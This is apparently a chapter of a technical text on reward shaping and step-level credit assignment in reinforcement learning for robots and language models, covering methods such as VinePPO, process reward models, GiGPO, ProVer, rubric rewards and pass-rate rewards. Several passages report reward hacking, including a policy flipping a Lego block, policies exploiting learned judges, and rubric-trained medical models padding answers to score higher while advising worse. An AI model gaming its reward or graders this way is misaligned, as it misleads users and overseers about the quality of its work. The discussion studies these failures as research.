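If the program learns the potential during training, Φ changes between steps. *Reward Shaping* credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending the theorem to this case. The program has to add γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ) to the reward, using each state's potential at the time the agent is in that state. The value added on entering a state then equals the value subtracted on leaving it, so the terms still cancel. If the program used the latest version of Φ for both terms, it could add 5 when the agent entered a state and subtract only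 3 when it left, leaving the agent with extra reward.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. Potential-based shaping improved learning speed only marginally, but it was much less sensitive to how the rewards were scaled. This fits the theorem, because doubling a potential doesn't change the best policy, while doubling an ordinary bonus can make the bonus worth more than the task. The lower sensitivity may matter more than speed to an engineer who would otherwise have to tune many weights.

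### Rewards written by hand and by language models

Many robot rewards still consist of hand-weighted terms that depend on the agent's current state instead of on a change in potential. In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the terms for a two-wheeled robot include a weight of 5 for having the wheels on the ground and the head off it, 3 for matching the commanded speed, and 2 for continuing to drive forward. Rewarding these at every step is fine here because staying upright and following commands is largely the task itself. If the terms were only hints towards a distant goal, the agent could keep collecting them forever instead of reaching it.

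The difficulty is that terms written for different purposes can conflict. A soccer robot should speed the ball up when it kicks and slow it down when it traps a pass. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) deals with this by paying only the rewards of the skill that is currently active, plus some that all skills share:

rₜ = rₜ(shared) + rₜ(active skill)

Further conditions, such as whether the robot has possession of the ball, switch individual reward terms on and off. This makes it easier to specify what each skill requires, but gives the designer more chances to make a mistake. For instance, if the robot could choose the active skill itself, it might choose whichever gave the most reward.

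Some reward mistakes don't involve a loop. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent turned the block upside down. If the designers had used that height as a potential and given a separate reward for a finished stack, the agent would have lost the points for flipping when the episode ended. The potential rule can keep badly chosen intermediate rewards from changing the goal, but the task reward itself still has to be correct.

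Language models can take over some of this work. In Eureka (2023), GPT-4 wrote several reward functions as code, the system trained a policy with each one, and GPT-4 revised the best reward function based on the results. This automates the trial and error that engineers do by hand, but it still needs a separate measure of success to decide which policy is best. That measure can be sparse because it only has to rank policies after training. But if no policy ever succeeds, a measure that only counts successes can't rank the reward functions.

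A search of this kind can also select a reward function that exploits a flaw in the measure of success, just as a policy can exploit a faulty verifier. As a precaution, the language model could write only the potential, and the training program could compute the differences in potential. The best policy would then stay the same whatever code the model wrote, and a bad suggestion would only slow training.

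## Crediting single steps in a language model's answer

A designer can measure a robot's progress by its distance from the goal, but there is no obvious way to measure how close a half-finished proof is to completion. GRPO avoids having to measure progress by giving every token of an answer the same advantage. As a result, training makes sound steps in a failed solution less likely and pointless detours in a correct one more likely.

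Much of this misplaced credit cancels out over many answers. Crediting individual steps could reduce the noise and, with some methods, let the model learn from a group in which every answer failed. But it needs information that the final mark doesn't contain, and getting that information takes computation or human labour, or means accepting less reliable information.

### Measuring a step with extra attempts

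The value of an unfinished answer is the probability that the current policy will complete it correctly. If the policy succeeds in 30% of attempts from just before a step and in 70% from just after it, the step has an advantage of 0.4. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimates these probabilities directly by feeding the unfinished text back to the model, sampling K continuations, and taking the fraction that reach the right answer. It does this at every boundary between steps and gives all the tokens in a step the same advantage. The model does not train on the continuations.

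A success rate p measured from K attempts has a variance of p(1 − p)/K. The error in the difference between two independent estimates is therefore

standard error = √((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3)/K) = √(0.42/K)

| Continuations from each point | Standard error | Chance of estimating no effect | Chance of estimating a harmful effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 42% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 19% | 7% |
| 9 | 0.22 | 4% | 2% |
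| 256 | 0.04 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Kazemnejad and colleagues used nine continuations by default and found that most steps hardly change the chance of success. If that chance is 50% both before and after a step, nine continuations from each point give the step a credit of about 0.24, positive or negative, purely by chance. This is still less than the 0.5 that the step would get from GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The errors also partly cancel within an answer, because an estimate that is too high adds to the credit for one step and subtracts the same amount from the next.

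An answer with ten equal steps has nine boundaries, so generating nine continuations from each adds about 40 full answers' worth of text. The measured slowdown was smaller, partly because modern software generates many continuations at once. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared their method with PPO, which trains a second network to estimate values. Each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO for a model with 7 billion parameters, and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. But their method needed fewer rounds, and matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time on the larger model and one-third on the smaller. On the smaller model, raising K, the number of continuations from each boundary, from 1 to 3 to 9 improved accuracy each time and shortened the training needed to reach a given accuracy.

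PPO's value network was bad at comparing steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the network gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did little better than chance. It still looked well trained by a standard measure, explaining 70–90% of the variance in returns. A network can explain that much variance by telling easy problems from hard ones, without learning which step helps on a given problem.

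Extra attempts work poorly when success is very rare, as Prakash and Buvanesh found with their star-shaped networks. On the ten-switch lock, setting the first switch correctly raises a random policy's success rate by only 1/1,024. Measuring that difference with a standard error half its size would take about 12,000 continuations from before the switch is set and another 12,000 from after.

### Training a model to judge steps

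A process reward model scores each step of an answer without any new attempts. Early versions learned from human labels. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared step labels with final-answer labels on school-level maths problems. Both led to similar numbers of right answers, but step labels, or a reward model that imitated them, led to fewer reasoning mistakes in those answers. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used human step labels on solutions to harder competition problems. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), these labels improved performance by about 8% over outcome labels. That figure comes from using the reward model to pick the best of many finished answers, so it doesn't show how well the reward model would work during training.

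Human labels are expensive, so researchers looked for automatic ones. Math-Shepherd, from late 2023, labels a step by having a model continue from it several times and checking whether the continuations reach the right answer. *VinePPO* measures steps in much the same way, but Math-Shepherd then trains a network to predict the labels, so later training needs no continuations. However, the labels depend on the model that wrote the continuations. A better model might still reach the right answer from a step where that model failed.

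Labels from a few attempts are also unreliable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* measured this for whole prompts by labelling the same collection twice. With 8 to 16 attempts per prompt, only 63% to 73% of the prompts labelled hard at least once were labelled hard both times, and reaching 90% would take an estimated 242 attempts. Step labels near a threshold have the same problem.

*AutoPSV* (2024) labels steps without generating continuations. It trains a verifier on final answers, then uses it to score unfinished ones. If the verifier is ideally trained, each score estimates the chance of eventual success. A step is labeled an error if it causes a sharp relative fall in the score, for instance from 0.8 to 0.4. This labeling takes little compute, but the verifier's mistakes in scoring unfinished answers carry over into the labels.

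In their 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's researchers explained why they had given up on process reward models. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and their correctness is hard to judge because automatic labels may be poor and human labeling does not scale. The researchers also expected the policy to exploit any learned reward model, and retraining that model would complicate the process. They still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers.

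Math-Shepherd's labels estimate Q, the expected return after a step. Rewarding an answer with the sum of its steps' Q values can encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose that solving a special case of a problem earns 0.6 points, solving the general case earns 1, and each takes two steps. A reference model chooses each approach half the time. It completes the special case every time it tries, but the general case in only 10% of attempts.

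| Approach, if completed | True reward | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special case | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| General case | 1 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 | −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 |

The sum of Q favours the special case because it counts a good position again at every step. The advantages count only changes, so they add up to the true reward minus 0.35, the reference model's average reward at the start. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that maximising the advantages of any reference policy, even a poor one, gives the same best policy as the original task. This result follows the same logic as the shaping theorem for changes in potential. The paper also constructs a task in which maximising Q loses at least a third of the achievable reward.

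Setlur and colleagues had already used such advantages as rewards in *Rewarding Progress*, with a separate model, the prover, as the reference. A prover that always succeeds or always fails gives every step an advantage of zero. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but training may still fail to find it. In Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment, for example, the model learned nothing even with capable provers.

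PRIME, another method from 2025, gets token rewards from outcome marks alone. It trains a copy of the language model, φ, as a reward model and compares it with a fixed reference version:

reward for token t = β log( π_φ(token t) / π_ref(token t) )

If the trained copy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.69β. Training adjusts the copy so that the sum of these rewards predicts the verifier's mark for the whole answer. This training continues on new answers as the policy changes. PRIME answers some of DeepSeek's objections because it needs no definition of a step and no step labels, and because fresh marks can correct a reward model that the policy has begun to exploit. But the marks constrain only the sum, so an undeserved reward for one token can go unnoticed if another token's reward is too low by the same amount.

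Learned judges remained an active research topic in 2026, especially for agents. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) trains a judge from the final outcomes of agents' runs and limits the influence of its unreliable scores. It reports higher success rates across five benchmarks and three models, with gains of up to 4.1 percentage points. But in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) warn that a judge can be inaccurate, become less reliable as the policy changes, and reward behaviour that exploits its mistakes. In their experiments, CriticSearch, which turns a language model's verdicts on single actions directly into credit, raised GRPO's average score by only 0.2 points for one model and 2.2 for another.

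### Comparing actions taken in the same state

When agents use websites or other tools, different runs often reach the same state. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) compares the actions taken from these shared states. Suppose that four of eight shopping runs reach the same page of search results. Two open the first product and eventually succeed, while the other two open the second product and fail. Comparing these four runs suggests that the first product was the better choice, without requiring any additional runs.

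*SIRI* (2026) gives the formula for combining the two comparisons:

A(action) = A(episode) + ω A(step)

The episode term compares the whole run with the others in its group, as GRPO does. The step term, weighted by ω, compares the return from each action onwards with the returns of actions taken in the same state. Later rewards count for less, so an action that leads to success in two more steps gets more credit than one that leads to success in ten.

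*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), which introduced the method, reports much better results than GRPO on household and shopping tasks. It also notes that small differences or noise can make the same state look different. If no states match, the step term is zero and the method reduces to GRPO. This would happen with most maths solutions, since two solutions are rarely identical beyond the first few words.

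Matching can also group different states. *PGPO* (2026) treats two states as the same when the agent sees exactly the same observation, but two runs may show the same page even though one agent has already put the wrong product in its basket. *PGPO* also objects that the credit for each action still depends on how its own run ended. A good choice gets a low score if the agent makes a mistake later, and if all runs fail, the comparison can't show which actions were better. When each action appears in only one run, its estimate is as noisy as one from a single continuation.

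Later comparisons with GRPO gave mixed results. Jung and colleagues averaged scores across household, shopping and search tasks. In *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged exact-match accuracy across seven sets of questions that an agent answers by searching Wikipedia.

| Model | Tests | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | household, shopping, search | 54.07 | 55.53 |
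| Qwen3.5-4B | household, shopping, search | 60.12 | 59.90 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | search | 37.19 | 36.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | search | 37.82 | 41.09 |

### Letting a judge choose which steps to test

Extra attempts are more trustworthy than a judge's opinion, but running them at every step is expensive. Jung and colleagues combine the two in a method called ProVer, for "propose, verify, credit". It applies only to groups in which some runs succeed but fewer than half do:

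1. A language model compares a successful run with the failed ones and picks a segment of at most four turns that may have made the difference.
2. The program restores the environment to its state just before the segment and runs the current policy from there eight times. It then does the same from just after the segment.
3. If the success rate is higher after the segment, the program adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of the segment's tokens. Otherwise the advantages stay as they were.

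If three of eight runs started before the segment succeed, and six of eight started after it do, the tokens in the segment gain 0.375 in credit, the difference between the two success rates. The judge only proposes which segment to test, so a mistaken proposal mostly wastes 16 runs.

Jung and colleagues report that ProVer raised the average score from 54.07 to 59.43 for the 2-billion-parameter model (a relative gain of 9.91%) and from 60.12 to 64.40 for the 4-billion-parameter model (a relative gain of 7.12%). Giving GRPO the same number of additional attempts did not help on average, so the gain did not come simply from using more data.

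The choice of segment also mattered. When the program tested a random segment instead of one the judges picked, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.7, slightly below plain GRPO. On the search task, only 19.5% of random segments appeared to raise the success rate, compared with 58–72% of those the judges picked. SPO-chain, which measures success at fixed points along successful runs, tested more places than ProVer but averaged well below it, at 50.45 and 60.55 on the two models.

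A stronger judge did not produce a better policy. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.4 with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 64.4 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and 62.8 with Qwen3.5-9B, which is smaller still. This may mean that judging needs little skill, as Jung and colleagues suggest. But the differences are small and show no consistent trend with judge strength, so they could also come from chance variation between training runs. The published error margins come from three evaluation runs and may not capture that variation.

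Keeping only positive differences also introduces a bias. If a segment has no effect and the policy succeeds half the time, eight attempts from each side of it still show an improvement 40% of the time, and the average bonus is about 0.1. Some irrelevant actions therefore get extra credit, but this is probably not very harmful because the bonus can only strengthen behaviour from a successful run.

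ProVer generated between 2% and 17% more text than GRPO, depending on the task. Total time per update rose by about 10% on the household tasks but by 62% on the search task. The judge cost between 4 and 11 US cents per update. The program must also be able to return the environment to an earlier state, and this requirement may matter more in practice than the extra text, time and money. Going back is easy in a simulator but often impossible on a live website, where an order or a message may be irreversible.

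### Crediting a search for the evidence it finds

A search agent may find the right document and still give the wrong answer. If every run in the group fails, GRPO gets no training signal from that search, and neither GiGPO nor ProVer helps. Wang and colleagues' Evidence-based Credit Assignment (ECA) gives the search credit for making the correct answer easier to guess.

During training, a frozen copy of the current policy reads the question and the documents found so far, and the program records how likely that copy considers the known correct answer. The potential of a set of documents D is the average log-probability of the answer's L tokens:

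Φ(D) = (1/L) Σ log π(answer token | question, D, earlier answer tokens)

The copy's input excludes the agent's reasoning and search queries. Otherwise, the agent could raise the score by mentioning likely answers in its reasoning, without finding any evidence.

Suppose the question is where a film's director was born, and the answer is a single token. At first, the copy gives the right city a probability of 1%. The first search finds the director's name and leaves the probability at 1%. The second search uses the name to find the birthplace and raises the probability to 50%. The potential goes from −4.6 to −4.6 to −0.7. In the more successful version of the method, each search gets credit for the whole gain from that point to the end, so both searches get credit for the rise to 50%. A third search that returned only documents the agent already had could never earn positive credit.

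The program then compares these gains with those of other runs on the same question, using only runs from the opposite half of the group as a baseline. If only one run out of eight found something useful and the baseline included that run, its standardised score would be about 2.5 whether the gain was large or small. The program then multiplies the result by 0.1 and adds it to the advantage of the search and the reasoning just before it. The addition is never larger than 0.2, so in a group with mixed results the final answer still matters most.

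ECA raised exact-match accuracy from GRPO's 37.19% to 38.22% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 37.82% to 42.62% for the 7-billion-parameter one, gains of 1.03 and 4.80 percentage points. Part of the larger gain is due to a weak baseline. GRPO did hardly better with the larger model than with the smaller one, while RLOO, a similar method that also uses only outcomes, reached 40.56% with the larger model, 2.06 points below ECA.

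The method also changed how the smaller model searched. Under GRPO, 42% of its runs repeated a query. Under ECA, 25% did.

A signal in failed groups did not guarantee a better score than GRPO's. ECA produced a signal in 97.8% of the groups in which every run of the smaller model failed. A variant that credited only the words of the query, and not the reasoning before it, did so in 98.0% of them but scored 35.27%, worse than GRPO. Crediting the entire run for its first search also did worse than GRPO.

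ECA changes the training objective because it rewards finding evidence even when the answer is wrong. Deducting the final potential, as the shaping theorem requires, would preserve the original objective, but a failed run would then earn no net reward for the evidence it found. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs a reference answer, that they tested it only on search questions, and that a document can be useful without making the final answer more likely. Compiler messages or test results might play a similar role for coding agents, but the researchers leave that to future work.

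### When outcomes are enough

The experiments show that step credit can improve training, but not that the final result lacks the necessary information. Jia and colleagues study this for a learner that has a fixed collection of past episodes and cannot run new ones. With process supervision, the collection records the reward for every step. With outcome supervision, it records only their sum, R. They propose recovering step rewards by choosing the function r that best fits the sums:

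minimise Σ ( r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R )², summed over all recorded episodes

The learner fills in the missing rewards with r and then uses any method designed for step rewards.

At first sight, this should fail, because many sets of step rewards have the same sum. But suppose every episode begins with action A or B, passes through the same middle state, and ends with action C or D. If r gives the right total for all four combinations, any error in A's reward must also be in B's, and C and D must both have the opposite error. The individual rewards may be wrong, but every route has the right total, so the learner still picks the best route. Jia and colleagues prove a general version of this. For n episodes of H steps, the error in estimating a policy's return is at most on the order of

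H^(3/2) × √(C log|ℛ| / n)

|ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one. C measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the policy that collected the data did. Process supervision also depends on this coverage. Jia and colleagues therefore conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder, apart from factors that grow as a power of H.

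Those factors can still be large. Keeping the same guarantee for an episode ten times as long could take 1,000 times as many episodes. The coverage condition is even more restrictive. For example, a random policy might make ten left-or-right choices, while the new policy always chooses correctly. If the state is only the number of choices made so far, each correct choice is twice as common under the new policy, so C is 2. On the ten-switch lock, the state includes all the earlier settings. A random policy reaches the correct final setting once in 1,024 episodes, so C is 1,024, and it doubles with every extra switch.

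A language model's answer is much more like the lock, because two answers rarely share the same text for long. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when each token is an action, their measure of coverage is essentially the same as coverage of whole answers. Their result is more useful in settings such as robotics, where a robot can reach the same position by different routes.

"Process supervision" also has a narrower meaning in the theory than in research on language models. The theory's step rewards are parts of the task's own reward and add up to the outcome. On the lock, those parts are nine zeros followed by the final 0 or 1, so revealing them adds no information beyond the outcome. A teacher who marks each switch right or wrong provides ten bits that are not in the lock's reward. Showing that the total reward is nearly as useful as the separate step rewards therefore doesn't show that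 a final mark is nearly as useful as a teacher who checks every line.

The problem is different when the learner can choose what to try next. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, and separately Chatterji and colleagues, studied learning from feedback given once per episode in 2021. Such work assumed that rewards have a simple structure, usually a linear one. With linear rewards, each step's reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, with fixed but unknown weights, so each episode's total gives one linear equation in those weights. The learner can work out the weights from enough varied episodes, just as a shopper could work out the price of each item from the totals of enough different bills.

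Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, drop the requirement for such a structure. Their algorithm considers pairs of a reward function and a value function, favours pairs that fit the outcomes so far and promise a high return, and then tries the policy that the chosen pair recommends. To get within ε of the best return, it needs at most about

C_cov d H³ / ε²

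episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d reflects how many parameters the candidate functions have. C_cov, the coverability, is the value of C that the best possible data collection could achieve for all policies at once. The candidates must include the true reward and value functions, at least approximately. They must also satisfy a condition called Bellman completeness, which roughly means that looking one step ahead from any candidate value function gives another function that the learner can represent.

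Chen and colleagues show that if a learner fits the rewards first and explores afterwards, it can get stuck in a region that provides no further information, so in the worst case it never finds a good policy. The joint search takes a lot of computation, but they give a simpler algorithm for environments where the same action always has the same effect, as when a language model adds a token to a text. This algorithm makes each decision easier to compute, but it does not reduce the number of possible answers. On the lock, coverability is 1,024 and doubles with every extra switch.

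Chen and colleagues also prove that learning from step rewards can take exponentially fewer episodes than learning from outcomes. A two-step version of the lock shows how. In the first step, the agent sets all the switches at once and earns a reward of f, the fraction it set correctly. In the second, it earns 1 − f, plus an extra 1 if the lock opened. An agent that sees both rewards learns how many switches were right, so the number of episodes it needs grows more slowly than the number of switches. An agent that sees only the total gets 1 for every wrong combination and 2 for the right one, so it has to try combinations until one works, and each extra switch roughly doubles the number of episodes it needs. The example in their proof also has only two steps, and the agent already knows how its actions change the state.

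The need for step rewards can also depend on the algorithm. The path-finding study by Wang and colleagues, which found that policy gradients reduce the variety of correct paths, also tested Q-learning with two kinds of reward. The outcome reward is 1 for reaching the target by a fully valid path. The process reward gives 1 for reaching the target, even by an invalid path, and subtracts 1 for each move between unconnected points. Q-learning produced biased value estimates with only the outcome reward, and the process reward removed the bias.

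Their assumptions suggest one way the bias can arise. The network predicts the next move from only the current point and the target, so its prediction cannot reflect whether the path so far is valid. Suppose the model jumps from point 1 to point 4, which are not connected, and then moves correctly from 4 to the target, 9. The outcome reward is 0, which lowers the estimate for the correct last move. The estimate for the jump comes from the value of point 4, which may be high because valid paths also go through it. With the process reward, the jump immediately receives a penalty of 1, and the last move still receives a reward of 1.

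With the process reward, Q-learning could keep several correct paths and learn from an older policy's episodes. The process reward was easy to provide here because a program can check whether two points are connected. Wang and colleagues' policy gradient learned to find correct paths from the same outcome rewards without step rewards, which supports Jia and colleagues' suggestion that weak results from outcome rewards may be due to the algorithm.

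## Replacing the single bit with richer feedback

Most methods for crediting individual steps still depend on a final grade of right or wrong. Other kinds of feedback can give the learner more information. A person can compare two answers, a judge can check an answer against a list of criteria, a program can return an error message, and a stronger model can grade every token. Some of this feedback is also available for tasks that no program can grade, such as giving medical advice.

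### Comparisons and thumbs

A comparison of two answers has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit. A ranking of four answers has 24 possible orders, so it carries at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. The ranking settles six pairwise comparisons but carries fewer than six bits because some of the comparisons follow from others.

When success is rare, a comparison can still give the learner far more information than a final mark. Suppose someone compares two random attempts at the ten-switch lock and picks the one with more switches set correctly, choosing at random if they tie. That choice gives about 0.8 bits of information on the combination, while the final marks of both attempts together give about 0.02.

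People can't compare millions of answers during a training run, so developers train a reward model on a limited number of comparisons and let it score the rest. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

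If the reward model gives two answers the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first, and if the first scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Because the reward model is a neural network, each comparison also changes its scores for similar answers, including ones that nobody has compared.

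A reward model's scores are less reliable for answers unlike those that people compared. If people usually preferred the longer of two answers because it was more complete, the model may learn to favour length itself. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to overfit length, formatting and the biases of the people who made the comparisons. A policy can then keep writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

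Optimising a reward model's score also favours answers that the model overrates by chance. If 1,000 answers are equally good and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring answer is overrated by about 3.2 on average. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, who measured the effect using a "gold" reward model in place of the true objective. Beyond a certain point, further training against the learned reward model lowered the gold score. Averaging several reward models reduces the problem, as does a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

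Many products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for a single answer, with no second answer to compare. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from such ratings without a separate reward model. It measures how much more probable an answer is under the policy than under a fixed reference model:

h = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Training raises σ(β(h − z)) for an answer with a thumbs-up and σ(β(z − h)) for one with a thumbs-down, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The baseline z estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall, and β sets how quickly the effect of a rating levels off. Once the policy strongly favours an answer that people liked, σ is almost flat and that answer has little further influence. Separate weights for the two kinds of rating can compensate when one is much more common.

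A thumbs-up, like a verifier's mark, carries at most one bit. KTO's advantage is that ratings are easy to collect where no verifier exists. Preference methods are often used in such settings, where there is no binary correctness reward to compare them with at equal compute.

### Checklists as rewards

A rubric breaks an overall judgment into a list of criteria. For each prompt, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A second model judged the answers. In one version of the method, it checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

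reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion, this is an ordinary binary reward. Ten equally weighted criteria could provide up to ten bits if reported separately, but their sum provides at most 3.5 bits. On the lock, the number of correct switches provides an average of 2.7 bits per random episode, compared with 0.011 bits for the final mark.

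Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. In their best version, the judge model received the whole rubric and gave each answer one overall score. They compared this with a reward from a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The rubric version did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative gains over another graded reward, so they do not show whether a rubric beats a binary reward. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and on HealthBench, so part of the gain there may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

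A smaller experiment on medical prompts separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for comparison | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

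The reference answer and the rubric each added about 8 points alone, and together they added 12. Rubrics can also supplement a verifier. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise maths solutions for faulty steps that a check of the final answer would miss.

*Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI. The researchers used 3,000 samples to train Qwen2.5-14B on tasks that require many calls to tools such as calendars and databases. They rewarded each run according to the share of essential criteria it met.

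| Result on the MCP Atlas benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the criteria | 23.5% | 30.4% |
| Tasks with a score of at least 0.50 | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| Tasks with a score of at least 0.75 | 7.7% | 17.3% |

The share of tasks above each threshold more than doubled, although coverage rose by only 7 points. This can happen when many scores start just below a threshold. Before training, the model often ran out of turns without finishing, so part of the gain may come from learning when to stop.

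Dumitru and colleagues credit the partial rewards, which give a run 0.6 instead of 0 for completing three of five essential steps. They argue that with a binary reward, most training batches would have provided no signal, since over 85% of runs did not fully solve the task. But they don't report training with a binary reward. If the pass rate were 15% on every task, 73% of groups of eight runs would contain both a success and a failure, and so provide a signal. Their argument would be stronger if full solutions were much rarer than 15%, or if nearly all of them came from a few easy tasks.

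### When easy criteria outweigh the task

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the patient should receive only about 150 at first because rapid correction is risky. The table shows how two possible answers score under the weights used in training, leaving out the rubric's one pitfall criterion.

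| Criterion | Weight | Right dose, no explanation | Good explanation, wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit, a blood measurement | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
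| Reward | | 0.23 | 0.77 |

An answer that recommends 400 units can therefore receive more than three times the reward of one that gives only the right dose. A complete answer would still receive the most, but if the dose is hard to learn, a policy can get most of the reward without learning it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this kind of failure in training. When Qwen3-4B was trained on weighted sums of medical criteria, its coverage of such criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria from doctors, which measure whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote four times as much. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was nearly 11,000 characters long and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

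A language model did the scoring, so doctors might disagree about the size of the loss, but two other comparisons without a rubric also favoured the untrained model's medical answers. The incentive was also visible before training, when naming one more relevant item in an answer raised its reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

To stop easy criteria from compensating for an important one, the same researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit only if the answer met every criterion in a group. They also gave each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. The trained model then scored 35.0 for coverage and 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, better than with the weighted sum but well below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping also makes the reward sparser. If an answer meets each criterion half the time, independently,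 it meets all the criteria in a group of five only 3% of the time, and in a group of ten about 0.1% of the time, as with the ten-switch lock.

Even a good rubric depends on a judge that applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) examined criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to medical questions, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these judgments early in training and 65% at the end. With a stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge stopped improving after 200 updates and then lost a quarter of its gain.

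### Partial credit for programs

Unit tests can provide partial credit with fewer resources. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models rewarded for the share of tests passed with models given 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Each training run had 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 programs per problem.

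| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the first of these runs, but it did not reliably improve the final result. With 16 attempts per problem, the binary reward did better every time.

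The partial rewards were plentiful, but they often ranked failed programs in the wrong order. In one problem, the program had to replace every number in a grid with the remainder when the product of all the other numbers is divided by 12,345. A brute-force solution multiplied everything into one huge number and passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program was closer to an efficient solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests, so it received a lower reward even though it needed less repair. On the lock, by contrast, every additional correct switch brings the agent closer to the full combination.

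To see how common this was, Li and colleagues had a language model classify the failed programs for 392 problems where no attempt in the group passed every test. For 57% of these problems, training on the share of tests passed would have made a promising program less likely and an unpromising one more likely. The combined update from a group barely changed the probability of a correct solution.

*RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests a program passes before its first failure, so a program that passes half of them before failing earns 0.25. This increases the extra reward for passing every test but leaves the ranking of failed programs unchanged. Li and colleagues used partial credit for the first third of training and a binary reward afterwards, and got about the same results as with a binary reward throughout.

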